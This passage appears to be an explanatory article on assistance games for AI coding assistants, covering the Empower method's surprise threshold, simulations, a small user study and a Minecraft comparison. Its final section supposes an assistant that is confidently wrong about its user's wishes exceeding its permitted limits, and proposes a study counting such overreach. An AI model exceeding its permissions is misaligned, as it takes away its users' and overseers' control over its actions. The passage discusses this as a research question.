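For training, the program takes some existing code, cuts it at a random point and looks at what the author wrote next. A language model π̂ estimates how likely that continuation was. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch that stays below a threshold of surprise, η:

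$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}$$

Here ℓ<sub>1:n</sub> is the code so far, and i counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simulations η was 0.32, so the whole stretch needed a probability of at least 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 81% and all four have 24%. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

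Empower does not require anyone to rate suggestions or state a goal. In simulations on 554 programming problems, a simulated programmer succeeded more than twice as often with a small model trained using Empower as with the best alternative. The simulated programmer was the same model that had written the training code, but Empower also had the highest success rate when a different model simulated the programmer.

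Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
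| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Going by these figures, the average person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. People seem to have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less and left them less to repair, not because it did more of the work. The study set η to 4, which participants in a pilot study had preferred. This threshold is much looser than the one in the simulations and lets through stretches with a probability as low as 6%. The tasks were all competitive programming problems, and the study didn't include an assistant that asked questions.

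Ellis and colleagues regard empowerment as a special case of the assistance game in which the person's range of choices stands in for her unknown reward. Empowerment works best when most goals need the same preparation, as all three pies need a crust, and less well when she wants someone to finish the job. In the Minecraft game, an assistant that built only what it could confidently predict the human would build completed 2.3% of the house, while the one trained in the assistance game completed 26%. Asking her a question is better than stopping if one answer would settle a large decision, but worse if the question would be more trouble than typing the next line.

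### Adoption by late 2026

Published attempts to apply assistance games to language models are still small. Ellis and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and GOOD doesn't train a model. In a version of their paper that cites work from 2026, Ma and colleagues write that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". None of the work described here involves training a frontier model by solving an assistance game. But companies don't publish everything about their training, so one of them may already train models on whole conversations with simulated users without calling it an assistance game.

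In theory, training in an assistance game could affect how well a model stays within the limits on what it is allowed to do. An assistant that was unsure whether its user would approve of exceeding those limits would often have a reason to ask first. But an assistant that was confident but wrong about what its user wants could still exceed the limits.

A fair test would give the same tasks and permissions to two equally capable models, one trained by RLHF and the other in an assistance game, and count how often each exceeded its permissions. A report that a model had overstepped its limits would not settle the question by itself, because it would not compare the two training methods.
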